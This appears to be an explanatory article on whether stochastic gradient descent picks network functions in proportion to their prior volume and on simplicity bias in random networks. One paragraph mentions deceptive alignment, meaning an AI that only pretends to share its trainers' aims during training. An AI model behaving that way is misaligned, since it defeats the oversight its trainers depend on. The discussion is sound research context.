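# Does gradient descent pick functions in proportion to their share of parameter space? The experiments and what they imply

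## The question and the probabilities being compared

Neural networks usually have far more adjustable numbers than training examples, so a network can fit its examples in an enormous number of ways. Most of these ways give useless answers on anything new, yet training tends to find one that works, and researchers still disagree about why. One proposed answer is that training reaches each way of fitting the examples about as often as you would by drawing the adjustable numbers at random and keeping only the draws that fit. If that is right, training usually finds good solutions because they occupy most of the space of settings that fit the examples, and the training procedure deserves less credit than it usually gets.

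### The memorisation puzzle

A network's weights are its adjustable numbers, and their values determine the function it computes, such as one that takes a photograph and returns a label like "truck". Developers train the network on a training set of correctly labelled examples and check the result on a separate test set. Training starts from random weights, usually drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) then takes a small batch of training examples, calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error on that batch, moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats with the next batch. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. A network generalises if it also does well on the test set, and it is overparameterised if it has more weights than training examples. Because the starting weights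 and the order of the batches are both random, two runs on the same data end at different weights and may give different answers on the test set.

Classical learning theory ties good performance on new data to limits on what a model can fit. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that this idea suits neural networks poorly. They took CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, replaced every training label with a random one, and trained ordinary networks without changing any settings. A small version of Inception, an image-recognition network, with about 1.6 million weights, fitted the random labels perfectly and took only modestly longer than it did with the true ones. Its test accuracy was 9.78 per cent, about what guessing would give. When trained on the true labels, the same network also reached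 a perfect training score, but it classified 85.75 per cent of the test images correctly. Neither run used weight decay or data augmentation, two common ways to reduce overfitting.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* weights can produce any labelling of *n* inputs that consist of *d* numbers each. For CIFAR-10 that comes to about 103,000 weights, less than a tenth of the number in any network they trained on it. It follows that a large enough network has some setting of its weights that fits both the 50,000 correctly labelled training images and the 10,000 test images given wrong labels. With that setting, the network would have zero training error and get every test image wrong. A network that generalises can have the same training error, yet SGD on the true labels does not end up at the setting that fails. Researchers call whatever favours one fitting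 solution over another an inductive bias, and the dispute is about where this bias comes from.

Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained twenty networks from different random starts on the true CIFAR-10 labels and another twenty on one fixed set of random labels. The networks trained on true labels largely agreed with one another on unseen images. Those trained on random labels memorised the training images but gave conflicting predictions on other images, with increasing confidence. Across starting weights, their predictions for any given test image were spread evenly over the classes. An account of how training selects among solutions has to explain why independent runs on true labels reach much the same function, while the outcome of training on random labels depends on the starting weights.

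### From weights to functions

Measuring how often training finds a given solution requires a rule for when two networks count as the same solution. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020), whose definitions most later work builds on, treats two networks as the same solution, or function, if they give the same labels to a small, fixed set of test inputs. The paper typically uses 100 test images and two classes, such as even and odd handwritten digits, so a function is a string of 100 zeros and ones.

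There are 2<sup>100</sup> such strings, or about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>, and an overparameterised network could produce any of them while fitting the training data. More than half contain between 47 and 53 errors, and only about one in 10<sup>25</sup> contains three or fewer. The networks that Mingard and colleagues trained on handwritten digits misclassified about two images in a hundred on average, so their inductive bias must be strong.

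This definition of a function is coarse. Two networks that agree on the 100 test images count as one function even if they disagree about every other image. The coarseness also makes counting possible, since doubling the size of the test set roughly squares the number of training runs an experimenter needs.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, gave a name to the rule that takes each setting of the weights to the function it computes. If Θ is the set of all possible weight settings and $\mathcal{F}$ the set of functions, the parameter-function map is

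$$\mathcal{M}: \Theta \to \mathcal{F}, \qquad \theta \mapsto f_\theta .$$

Many settings of the weights produce the same function. For example, swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the network's outputs. The number of settings that produce a function differs from one function to another, and the network's architecture (the arrangement of its units and connections) determines this number independently of the data.

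The prior probability of a function *f* is the chance that random weights compute it:

$$P(f) = \int \mathbf{1}[\mathcal{M}(\theta) = f]\; P_{\text{par}}(\theta)\, d\theta .$$

Here $P_{\text{par}}$ is the distribution from which the weights are drawn, and the bracketed term equals 1 when the weights θ compute *f* and 0 when they do not. The integral therefore gives the total probability of the weight settings that compute *f*. If the weights are drawn uniformly from a box, $P(f)$ is the share of the box's volume that belongs to *f*. If they are drawn from a bell curve, it is a weighted share, with likelier weights counting for more. This is why papers often use "probability" and "volume" interchangeably. Scherlis and Belrose (2025) remark in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* that hypotheses framed in either term make similar predictions.

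Next comes the training set *S*. The Bayesian posterior probability of *f* is its probability once *S* is known, and Bayes' rule gives it as

$$P_B(f|S) = \frac{P(S|f)\,P(f)}{P(S)} .$$

Mingard and colleagues let the likelihood $P(S|f)$ take only two values: 1 if *f* labels every training example correctly, and 0 otherwise. The denominator $P(S)$ is then the total prior probability of all the functions that fit *S*. The posterior is $P(f)/P(S)$ for each of these functions and zero for all others. Because every fitting function's prior is divided by the same $P(S)$, one that was a hundred times more likely than another before the data came in is still a hundred times more likely afterwards. Repeatedly drawing random weights and keeping only those that fit *S* would produce exactly this posterior.

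Nobody trains large networks by guess and check. The training probability is the chance that SGD, started from random weights and run on *S*, ends at *f*:

$$P_{SGD}(f|S) = \int P_{\text{start}}(\theta_0)\; \Pr\big[\mathcal{M}(\theta_{\text{end}}) = f \,\big|\, \theta_0, S\big]\; d\theta_0 .$$

The formula follows a training run from left to right. The starting weights θ<sub>0</sub> are drawn from the distribution $P_{\text{start}}$, SGD trains on *S* until it reaches final weights θ<sub>end</sub>, and those weights either compute *f* or do not. The integral averages this outcome over all starting weights. Mingard and colleagues estimated this quantity by training between ten thousand and a million networks per experiment and counting how often each function appeared. They normally stopped a run after the first epoch with no training errors, and they discarded runs that never reached that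 point.

The posterior depends on how much of the space of fitting weights *f* takes up, while the training probability depends on how many starting points lead to *f*, wherever they lie. Similarly, a lake with a large surface often has a large catchment area, but it need not. Mingard and colleagues did not expect the two probabilities to agree for an arbitrary learning method, so the agreement they reported for neural networks is an empirical finding that needs its own explanation.

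### An invented example

Suppose only three functions, A, B and C, fit a training set, with prior probabilities of 10<sup>-4</sup>, 10<sup>-6</sup> and 10<sup>-6</sup>. The total is 1.02 × 10<sup>-4</sup>, so guessing weights at random would take about 9,800 draws on average to find a network that fits. Dividing each prior by the total gives the posteriors. The last column, also invented, is used below.

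| Function | Prior | Posterior | Expected count in 1,000 SGD runs, if proportional | Errors on 100 test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10<sup>-4</sup> | 0.98 | 980 | 2 |
| B | 10<sup>-6</sup> | 0.01 | 10 | 2 |
| C | 10<sup>-6</sup> | 0.01 | 10 | 40 |

If SGD samples in proportion to the posterior, then 1,000 independent runs should end at A about 980 times and at B and C about ten times each. Chance will shift these counts a little, so seven or thirteen runs at B would be unremarkable. But three hundred would mean that SGD reaches B about thirty times as often as expected from its volume, and the optimiser itself would then be a source of inductive bias.

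Counting training runs can test proportional sampling only for functions that turn up often. If the example had a fourth fitting function with a prior of 10<sup>-12</sup>, its posterior would be about 10<sup>-8</sup>, and even a million runs would probably never produce it. For the rest, including nearly all the functions that generalise badly, Mingard and colleagues could compute approximate posteriors but had no training frequencies to compare them with.

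### Three separate claims

Discussions of this subject often run together three claims that need different evidence:

- (a) SGD matches the posterior function by function: $P_{SGD}(f|S) \approx P_B(f|S)$.
- (b) A typical random network that fits the training data generalises about as well as a trained one.
- (c) Random weights favour simple functions.

In 2018, Valle Pérez and colleagues relied on something close to (a), which they stated as an informal assumption: "Stochastic gradient descent samples the zero-error region close to uniformly." Mingard and colleagues later tested the function-by-function version by comparing trained networks with a Gaussian process approximation to the posterior.

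Claim (b) is the measurable part of the volume hypothesis. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) defines that hypothesis as the claim that, among weights with zero training error, the regions with low error on new data have a large volume. Its supporters usually add that this large volume is the main reason training finds those regions. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) studies generalisation without an optimiser by analysing a learning rule that picks at random among all the weights that fit the training data.

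Typical random networks can generalise as well as trained ones even when SGD departs widely from the posterior. In the example above, the posterior gives an average test error of about 2.4 per cent. If SGD ended at B 980 times and at A and C ten times each, the average error would also be about 2.4 per cent. An experimenter who compared only test errors would see no difference, although SGD had reversed the odds between A and B. A milder case occurred in practice when Mingard and colleagues examined the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical approximation to gradient descent on infinitely wide networks with infinitely small steps. Its average error on handwritten digits was 1.69 per cent, against 1.61 per cent for their approximation to the posterior. Yet functions that carried more than a fifth of the posterior probability never appeared in ten million samples from the kernel.

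The reverse inference, from similar distributions to similar average test errors, is safer, but only if the distributions match closely. If they were identical, their average test errors would be too. But Mingard and colleagues describe agreement that is typically within a factor of ten, which still allows the average errors to differ considerably. Suppose SGD reaches A, B and C with probabilities 0.82, 0.09 and 0.09. Each probability is within a factor of ten of the corresponding posterior probability, yet the average error is 5.4 per cent, more than double the average under the posterior.

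Mingard and colleagues separate the question of why overparameterised networks generalise at all from the question of how to make a network that already generalises do somewhat better. An extra three percentage points of error matters little for the first question, since random labelling would get half the images wrong, but it could be decisive for an engineer working on the second.

A match between SGD and the posterior does not by itself show that SGD favours simple functions. If A, B and C had equal priors, a perfectly proportional SGD would end at each about 333 times, with an average error of nearly 15 per cent. In the extreme case, where random weights produced all 2<sup>100</sup> labellings equally often, SGD could follow the posterior exactly and still get half the test images wrong. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) deliberately built a network roughly like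 this. With random weights it computes functions that look like white noise, and although gradient descent can train it, they found it practically useless. Proportional sampling preserves whatever preference the architecture already has, so it explains good generalisation only when combined with separate evidence that standard architectures prefer simple functions, and only where the pattern in the data is also simple.

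"Simple" must also mean something other than "probable", or claim (c) is true by definition. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes this point in *Simplicity arguments*, which discusses how AI systems might acquire their goals. He uses the term "trivial simplicity" for calling a hypothesis simple merely because it has a higher prior probability. To be substantive, the claim needs an independent measure of simplicity, such as how far a compression program can shorten the function's list of outputs.

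People who study whether training could produce a deceptive AI system became interested in this work because a system that only pretends to share its trainers' aims may behave throughout training exactly like one that does. Inductive bias would then determine which one training produces. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, cited the results of Mingard and colleagues as evidence that the path gradient descent takes matters little, and then argued from simplicity, which requires claim (c) as well as claim (a).

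## Why random weights tend to give simple functions

An experimenter can test whether random weights favour simple functions without training a network, by repeatedly drawing weights and recording which function the network computes. But a network of useful size can compute so many functions that counting repeats is hopeless, so the clearest measurements come from very small networks.

### Sampling a small network

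Valle Pérez and colleagues studied a network with seven inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units each and one output. The inputs and output are all 0 or 1. The hidden units are ReLUs, which leave positive signals unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Seven binary inputs have 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 combinations, so listing the network's outputs in order gives a string of 128 zeros and ones. This string specifies the function completely because it covers every possible input. There are 2<sup>128</sup> such strings, about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>, and the network can produce almost all of them.

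The authors drew ten billion sets of weights from one distribution and ten million from each of several others, and counted how often each function appeared. If all functions were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly contain no repeats. In fact some functions came up constantly. The *r*-th most common function had a probability close to

$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r \ln 2^{128}} \approx \frac{1}{88.7\,r},$$

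which is Zipf's law, a pattern familiar from the frequencies of words in a language. By this formula the most common function takes about one draw in 89, and the rarest about one in 3 × 10<sup>40</sup>. Bell-curve and uniform distributions of weights, with several different spreads, gave nearly the same curve. The authors concluded that P(f) ranges over about 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolation, since ten billion draws cannot directly measure a probability much below 10<sup>-10</sup>.

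The common functions were also simple by a measure called Lempel-Ziv complexity, which comes from a method of file compression. The method reads a string from left to right and cuts it into words, ending each word as soon as it stops being a copy of something earlier. A copy may overlap itself, so a repeating pattern costs one word however long it runs. The string 01010101 splits into 0, 1 and 010101, which makes three words. The less regular 01101000 splits into 0, 1, 10, 100 and 0, which makes five. The full measure averages the word counts from reading forwards and backwards, and multiplies by log<sub>2</sub> of the string's length *n*:

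$$K_{LZ}(x) = \log_2 n \times \frac{N_{\text{forwards}}(x) + N_{\text{backwards}}(x)}{2}.$$

For strings of eight symbols, log<sub>2</sub> *n* is 3. The regular string has three words in each direction and scores 9, while the irregular one has five words forwards and four backwards and scores 13.5. A string of identical symbols scores log<sub>2</sub> *n* by definition. For the network's 128-symbol strings, the multiplier is 7, so a function that always outputs 0 scores 7, and one whose outputs alternate 0101… scores 21.

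In a sample of a hundred million draws, Valle Pérez and colleagues found no function that was both probable and complex. The highest probability at each level of complexity fell roughly exponentially as complexity rose. They also tried a four-layer convolutional network, a type designed for images, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Counting was impossible at that size, so they calculated the probabilities of 250 randomly generated labellings from a Gaussian process, the distribution over functions that very wide random networks approach. Again, the simpler labellings were more probable. This evidence is weaker than that from the small experiment because it rests on an approximation and only 250 labellings.

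### The coding-theorem bound

The explanation that Valle Pérez and colleagues offered starts from a theorem by Leonid Levin about computer programs written at random. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string *x* is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints *x* on some fixed general-purpose computer. Suppose you write programs by tossing a coin for each bit. A particular program of *l* bits then turns up with probability 2<sup>-l</sup>, so the shortest program for *x* by itself gives *x* a probability of at least 2<sup>-K(x)</sup>. Longer programs may print *x* too, but Levin proved that they raise the probability by at most a constant factor:

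$$2^{-K(x)} \le P(x) \le 2^{-K(x)+O(1)}.$$

The O(1) term does not grow with *x*. A very short program can print a million zeros, so random programs print them far more often than any particular patternless string of a million digits.

A neural network is not a general-purpose computer, and its weights are not a program in the usual sense. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived a weaker result that covers any fixed procedure for turning inputs into outputs. For a network, the inputs are settings of the weights and the outputs are functions. The derivation goes as follows:

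1. Run the procedure on every possible input and list the outputs with their frequencies.
2. Give each output a codeword, with shorter codewords for more common outputs. Standard coding methods need about 1 − log<sub>2</sub> P(x) bits, so an output that turns up once in 1,024 draws gets a codeword of about 11 bits.
3. The codeword, plus instructions for rebuilding the list, is a full description of the output. K(x) therefore cannot exceed the codeword's length by more than the length of the instructions.
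4. If the procedure itself is easy to describe, the instructions are short, and P(x) can be at most about 2<sup>-K(x)</sup>.

Networks seem to meet the condition in step 4. The instructions for reading a list of weights, filling in the network and running it on every possible input are short, whereas a typical function on many inputs has no description much shorter than its full list of answers. With seven inputs, though, that list is only 128 bits, the size of 16 typed characters, so the length of the instructions is no longer negligible. The theory therefore gives no guarantee at this scale, and its success is an empirical finding that still needs explaining.

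K(x) also has the drawback that no program can calculate it for every string. To establish that a given program is the shortest, you would need to know which of the shorter ones eventually stop, and Alan Turing showed that no general method can settle this. Dingle and colleagues therefore replaced K with a computable stand-in, usually Lempel-Ziv complexity, and absorbed the unknown terms into two constants:

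$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f)+b}.$$

Here $\tilde{K}$ is the stand-in, and *a* and *b* depend on the network but not on the function. The value of *a* is roughly log<sub>2</sub> of the number of possible outputs, divided by their largest complexity. The substitution is an educated guess, not a theorem. It fails, for example, for a procedure that mostly produces strings like the digits of π, which a short program can print but in which a compressor detects no pattern. The formula still worked well for systems as different as RNA folding, a model of the body clock and a model of financial trading.

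### What the bound leaves open

The formula gives only an upper bound on probability, so a complex function cannot be very probable, but a simple one can be arbitrarily rare. For example, a perceptron, which is a network with no hidden layers, cannot compute "exactly one of these two inputs is 1", so that function has a probability of zero despite its very short description. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis, 2020) gives a less extreme example from RNA. Two folded shapes had the same complexity score, but one was about 560 times as probable as the other, because the rarer shape contains isolated bonds that are physically hard to form.

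Dingle and colleagues showed that outputs at least Δ bits below the ceiling have a combined probability of at most about 2<sup>-Δ+1</sup>, up to the usual unknown constant. For a gap of ten bits, this is one in 512. A random draw therefore usually lands fairly near the ceiling, though any particular simple function may be far below it.

A network with no bias at all would also satisfy the formula. If each of the 2<sup>128</sup> functions had probability 2<sup>-128</sup>, the most complex functions would be right at the formula's upper limit and the rest would be below it. The network with noise-like outputs that Teney, Hartmann and colleagues built comes close to this. The coding argument therefore shows that any bias must favor simple functions, but it doesn't show that a bias exists.

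### A proof of bias in the perceptron

Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, supplied a proof for the simplest case. Their perceptron multiplies each of *n* binary inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and answers 1 if the total is above zero. It has no threshold term, which would add a constant to the total. Let *T* be the number of the 2<sup>n</sup> possible inputs to which it answers 1. If positive and negative values of each weight are equally likely, then *T* is exactly uniform:

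$$P(T = t) = 2^{-n} \quad \text{for } 0 \le t < 2^n.$$

The proof first draws the sizes of the weights and then their signs. With two inputs, call the sizes *a* and *b*, with *a* larger. If both signs are positive, the perceptron outputs 1 for the inputs 10, 01 and 11, so *T* = 3. With +*a* and −*b* it outputs 1 for 10 and 11, so *T* = 2. With −*a* and +*b* it outputs 1 only for 01, so *T* = 1, and with two negative signs *T* = 0. The four sign patterns are equally likely, and each gives a different *T*. The proof extends this result to any number of inputs.

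With seven inputs, the function that always outputs 0 therefore has a probability of 1/128, compared with 2<sup>-128</sup> if all 2<sup>128</sup> functions were equally likely. Seven functions share the 1/128 probability of *T* = 1, and far more share the 1/128 probability of *T* = 64. On average, then, a lopsided function, with nearly all its outputs the same, is far more probable than a balanced one. Lopsided functions are also simple in one clear sense, since a formula for them need only list the few exceptions.

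The paper also proves that, for very wide networks, adding ReLU layers strengthens the preference for functions that give most inputs the same answer, under some conditions on the threshold terms. With many layers, the two functions that give every input the same answer take up almost all the probability. The paper reports one exception, a perceptron with no threshold term whose inputs are −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1. It always gives opposite answers to opposite inputs, so exactly half its answers are 1. Adding layers quickly restores the preference.

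A preference for constant outputs does little to help a network tell cats from trucks, so it cannot be the whole explanation. Among perceptron functions with exactly 64 ones, Mingard and colleagues found that the seven most probable each copy one of the seven inputs. They could not prove this further preference, and it was weaker when they drew the weights from a uniform distribution instead of a bell curve. Valle Pérez and colleagues had earlier trained networks using only target functions with equal numbers of zeros and ones, and the networks still made more errors on targets with higher Lempel-Ziv complexity.

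### Weakening the bias on purpose

These results all come from networks with a bias toward simple functions. One way to test whether the bias matters for generalisation is to weaken it. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* with tanh units, which squash any signal into the range from −1 to 1. In a deep tanh network with small weights, similar inputs become more alike as they pass through the layers. If the weights are large enough, small differences grow from layer to layer until similar inputs produce unrelated outputs, which researchers call the chaotic regime. The spread of the random weights, σ<sub>w</sub>, controls which regime a network is in. Changing σ<sub>w</sub> has little effect on ReLU networks, because multiplying their weights mostly rescales the signals.

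The authors again used seven binary inputs, with ten layers of 40 tanh units, and sampled 10<sup>8</sup> sets of weights at each of several values of σ<sub>w</sub> from 1 to 8. The probabilities at σ<sub>w</sub> = 1 resembled those of a ReLU network, but the preference for simple functions weakened as σ<sub>w</sub> increased. They then trained networks from 1,000 random starts on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. The networks with σ<sub>w</sub> = 8 did much worse than those with σ<sub>w</sub> = 1 on simple targets, and both did badly on very complex ones. The σ<sub>w</sub> = 1 networks most often settled on a function simpler than the target, while the σ<sub>w</sub> = 8 networks typically settled on more complex ones.

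What is surprising is that the σ<sub>w</sub> = 8 network still has a huge preference for simple functions. The authors estimate that its simplest functions are about 10<sup>25</sup> times as probable as the average function. This is not enough, because complex functions are so numerous. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2<sup>K</sup>. If each has a probability proportional to 2<sup>-αK</sup>, the total probability at complexity K is proportional to

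$$2^{K} \times 2^{-\alpha K} = 2^{(1-\alpha)K}.$$

When α is 1, the two effects cancel, and a random network's function is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. If α is 0.8, each function at a given level is about a trillion times less probable than each function 50 bits lower, but the higher level as a whole is about a thousand times more probable. Mingard and colleagues found a nearly flat distribution over Lempel-Ziv complexity at σ<sub>w</sub> = 1, and one heavily tilted towards complex functions at σ<sub>w</sub> = 8.

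The difference was also large after training. With 100 training inputs, ten thousand runs at σ<sub>w</sub> = 1 produced no function with a complexity much above 70, and ten thousand runs at σ<sub>w</sub> = 8 produced none much below it. So random weights can be far more likely to give any particular simple function than any particular complex one, and still give complex functions nearly all the time. Saying that a network "has a simplicity bias" is therefore not very informative without saying how strong the bias is.

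The authors looked for the same pattern in image classifiers. They trained fully connected tanh networks on 1,000 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on 5,000 from CIFAR-10. Test error rose with σ<sub>w</sub> and with depth, both of which make a network more chaotic. On MNIST, ten-layer networks with larger random weights also gave more complex labellings before training. When they randomly corrupted a quarter or half of the MNIST training labels, which makes the target more complex, the networks more strongly biased toward simple functions had a smaller advantage.

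Changing σ<sub>w</sub> in these experiments changes the prior, but it also changes the weights from which SGD starts, and large starting weights could harm training for unrelated reasons. The authors partly answer this objection for the Boolean functions. In a related set-up, they calculated the Bayesian posterior from a Gaussian process, without gradient descent, and it closely matched the trained networks. The objection is stronger for the image data, where they could not calculate the full posterior.

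### Other architectures, and transformers

The chaotic tanh network is an artificial case, but ordinary design choices matter too. According to the summary of work by Teney, Hartmann and colleagues in *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026), how complex a function a network tends to produce depends on its activation functions, on residual connections (which carry a signal past a layer unchanged) and on layer normalisation (which rescales the signals within a layer). In a 2025 follow-up, Teney and other co-authors designed activation functions that bias networks towards complex functions. The bias towards simplicity is therefore a property of common designs, not of neural networks in general.

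Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, appear to be especially biased toward simple functions once trained. Paren compared small transformers with multilayer perceptrons, which are plain fully connected networks, on a task called parity. Given a string of bits, the network must output whether the number of ones in half of the positions is odd, without being told which half. Longer strings make the task harder. The transformers were less affected by wrong labels and overfitted less, but they had difficulty learning the longer parities even with plenty of data. The multilayer perceptrons improved steadily with more examples. According to Paren, a study by Peters and colleagues earlier in 2026 reported that the transformer's bias is extreme enough for an experimenter to construct noisy data sets from which it fails to learn.

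These results come from trained networks, so they mix the effects of random weights and the optimiser. Paren's transformers also differed from the multilayer perceptrons in more than architecture. They had about 35 times as many weights, a lower learning rate, and two extra forms of regularisation. The comparison is suggestive, but it does not measure P(f). Mingard and colleagues themselves think much of the recent progress in systems such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the optimiser adds, beyond the preference for simplicity in random weights.

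### Simple in which language?

All this assumes that "simple" has a definite meaning, but the length of the shortest program for a string depends on the programming language. The usual defence is the invariance theorem, which states that switching between general-purpose languages changes K(x) by no more than a constant that is the same for every *x*. The constant hardly matters for very long strings, but for strings of 128 bits it can easily be larger than the complexities being compared. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) press this objection in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, a philosophical paper on why networks that fit their data perfectly can still generalise. They argue that which functions count as simple always depends on the encoding, since a hypothesis that is short in one encoding can always be made long by choosing another.

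Lempel-Ziv complexity has the same weakness, because the string for a function depends on the order in which you list the inputs. In the usual binary order, the string for the function that copies its last input is 0101…, which scores 21. If you shuffle the inputs, the string for the same function looks like noise. The network's probability of computing the function stays the same, because the experimenter chooses the order and it doesn't affect the network. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that the effect is negligible as long as the order is itself simple.

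A similar proviso seems to give the best answer to the wider objection. The derivation of the bound assigns short codewords to probable functions. On its own, this would make "simple" another word for "probable", which Carlsmith calls trivial simplicity. The claim has content because the code must come from a short description of the network. If the network is easy to describe in some language, then so are its highly probable functions, up to the constant. Such a function can therefore look complex only in a language where the network is complex too.

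If random weights are likely to produce a function, we can fairly safely infer that the function is simple, provided the system is large enough. The reverse inference, from simplicity to probability, depends heavily on the language used to describe the function. You could add any noise-like function to a programming language as a ready-made command, which would give it a very short description without making random weights any more likely to produce it. People need the reverse inference when they argue that training will probably produce some function, or some goal, because it is simple.

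The practical measures can also disagree badly. Besides Lempel-Ziv complexity, Valle Pérez and colleagues used the balance of zeros and ones (entropy), the number of operations in a shortened logical formula, and the critical sample ratio. The critical sample ratio is the share of inputs that have a close neighbour with a different answer, where neighbouring binary inputs differ in one position. The table gives the scores of three functions of seven inputs, calculated from these definitions.

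| Measure | Always 0 | 1 only if all seven inputs are 1 | Copies the last input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lempel-Ziv complexity | 7 | 17.5 | 21 |
| Entropy (0 to 1) | 0 | 0.07 | 1 |
| Operations in the formula | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Critical sample ratio (0 to 1) | 0 | 0.06 | 1 |

Copying one input is one of the simplest possible rules, and its formula needs no operations. But it is maximally complex when measured by entropy or the critical sample ratio. It was also among the most probable balanced functions in the perceptron experiment, so Lempel-Ziv complexity and formula length are better measures here. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that the measures broadly agreed across the many functions they sampled, and that P(f) fell as each measure rose. They left open which measure best captures the regularities of real data. This matters for the image experiments, where the evidence for simplicity rests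 on the critical sample ratio.

### Does simplicity explain generalisation?

Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that even if random weights favour simple functions, by a reasonable measure, this does not explain why networks generalise. In classical learning theory, a whole class of models is simple if it is limited in what it can fit. Theorems show that a model from such a class will probably do about as well on new data as on its training data, whatever the data are like. In the newer accounts, simplicity is a property of individual functions. Sterkenburg and colleagues count the account of Mingard and colleagues among these, and they know of no comparable theorem for individual functions. They think that using the name "Occam's razor" makes it look like an established principle of method that simple functions tend to be right, when this is a substantial assumption.

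The strongest reply uses a theorem that does not mention simplicity. Valle Pérez and colleagues applied a result from a branch of learning theory called PAC-Bayes. Let P(S) be the probability that random weights fit all *m* training examples, and let ε be the expected test error of a function drawn from the Bayesian posterior. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set,

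$$-\ln(1-\varepsilon) \;\le\; \frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(S)} + \ln\frac{2m}{\delta}}{m-1}.$$

With 10,000 training examples, two classes and δ set to 0.05, P(S) would be 2<sup>-10,000</sup> if random weights were equally likely to produce every labelling. The formula would then guarantee only that the error is at most about 50 per cent, no better than tossing a coin. If P(S) is instead e<sup>-2,000</sup>, or about 10<sup>-869</sup>, the error is at most about 18 per cent. A probability far too small for anyone to hit by guessing can therefore still guarantee fairly good generalisation, provided it is much larger than 2<sup>-10,000</sup>.

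Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated P(S) with a Gaussian process for two-class versions of standard image sets. For a convolutional network on MNIST, the guaranteed maximum error was 13.4 per cent and the actual error was 2.3 per cent. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 48.5 and 32.0 per cent, so the guarantee was barely better than the 50 per cent error expected from random guessing. As they replaced more of the training labels with random ones, the estimate of P(S) fell by many orders of magnitude, and the guaranteed maximum and actual errors rose together.

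Sterkenburg and colleagues anticipate a reply of this kind. They say bounds that depend on a prior are tight only when the prior suits the data, which is again an assumption about the world. They are right, but researchers can check this assumption on the training set, because they can estimate P(S) without test data. If SGD samples roughly from the posterior, a large enough P(S) explains good generalisation with no appeal to Occam's razor. But explaining why P(S) is so large for photographs and handwritten digits still requires the claim that such data follow simple patterns.

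### Complex targets

A preference for simple functions helps on simple targets but must hurt on others, because all learning methods do equally badly on unseen inputs when averaged over every possible target. When Valle Pérez and colleagues trained their small network on truly random functions, its error was at least as high as that of a learner that picks at random among the functions that fit the training data.

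Researchers disagree about why real data should suit the bias. One answer is that the world is simple, but Sterkenburg and colleagues find this too sweeping to explain much. They think it is more promising to study how people collect and organise data sets, and to study particular kinds of data. They cite Batterman and Woodward, who argue that natural images have a distinctive statistical structure that deep networks are well suited to exploit. They also cite Teney and co-authors, who found in 2025 that ReLU networks are close to ideal for classifying images but poorly suited to some other tasks, such as learning from tables of data.

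A simple function may fit both the training data and the test data and still be the wrong one. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* (2023) argues this for difficult problems such as vision. If a problem took evolution millions of years to solve, it probably has no trivial solution, and a network that seems to have found one is probably relying on a superficial cue in the data. Test images usually come from the same source as the training images and contain the same cue, so the mistake shows up only when the network is given images from a different source.

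## Proofs that functions with a small network take up more volume

The coding-theorem bound limits how probable a complex function can be, but it allows a simple function to be arbitrarily rare. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) proves a lower bound for functions that are simple in the sense that a small network can compute them. A much larger network with random weights computes any such function with at least a certain probability. That probability is tiny, but it is far higher than you would expect from the number of weights, and high enough to guarantee good generalisation from a moderate number of examples.

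### Counting the copies

The proof involves two networks. The teacher is a small network that computes the target, the rule that produced the labels. The student is the large network whose weights are drawn at random. The proof only requires that the teacher exists, so nobody has to find or train it.

Take a student with ten inputs, which can be any real numbers, 100 hidden units and one output, whose sign gives the class. It has no threshold terms, and each weight is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. There are 1,000 weights into the hidden units and 100 out of them, so 1,100 in total. Now suppose that a teacher with only two hidden units, and therefore 22 weights, computes the target. You can copy it into the student like this:

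1. Give two of the student's hidden units the same incoming and outgoing weights as the teacher's. This fixes 22 weights.
2. Set the outgoing weights of the other 98 hidden units to zero, so that these units cannot affect the output.
3. Give the 980 weights leading into those 98 units any values you like, since they no longer matter.

The copy constrains only 120 of the 1,100 weights. Each of the 120 has the right value with probability 1/3, so the target's prior probability is at least

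$$P(\text{target}) \ge 3^{-120} \approx 6 \times 10^{-58}.$$

Each setting of all 1,100 weights has a probability of 3<sup>-1100</sup>, or about 10<sup>-525</sup>. At least 3<sup>980</sup> of the student's weight settings therefore compute the target. A function that needs all 100 hidden units has no free weights of this kind.

The target's real prior is higher than 3<sup>-120</sup>. The teacher's two units could be any two of the 100, in either order, which multiplies the number of copies by up to 9,900. Two extra units can also cancel each other out instead of both being switched off. The proof ignores these possibilities because a lower bound is enough.

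Short programs are common among random strings of bits because they leave many bits unused, just as a small teacher leaves many of the student's weights unused. Buzaglo and colleagues imagine a language in which the computer ignores whatever follows the marker END, so the bits after a short program can take any value. If you instead choose uniformly from a list of valid programs with nothing after the marker, there are no unused bits, and a given short program is no more likely than a given long one.

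### From prior probability to a guarantee

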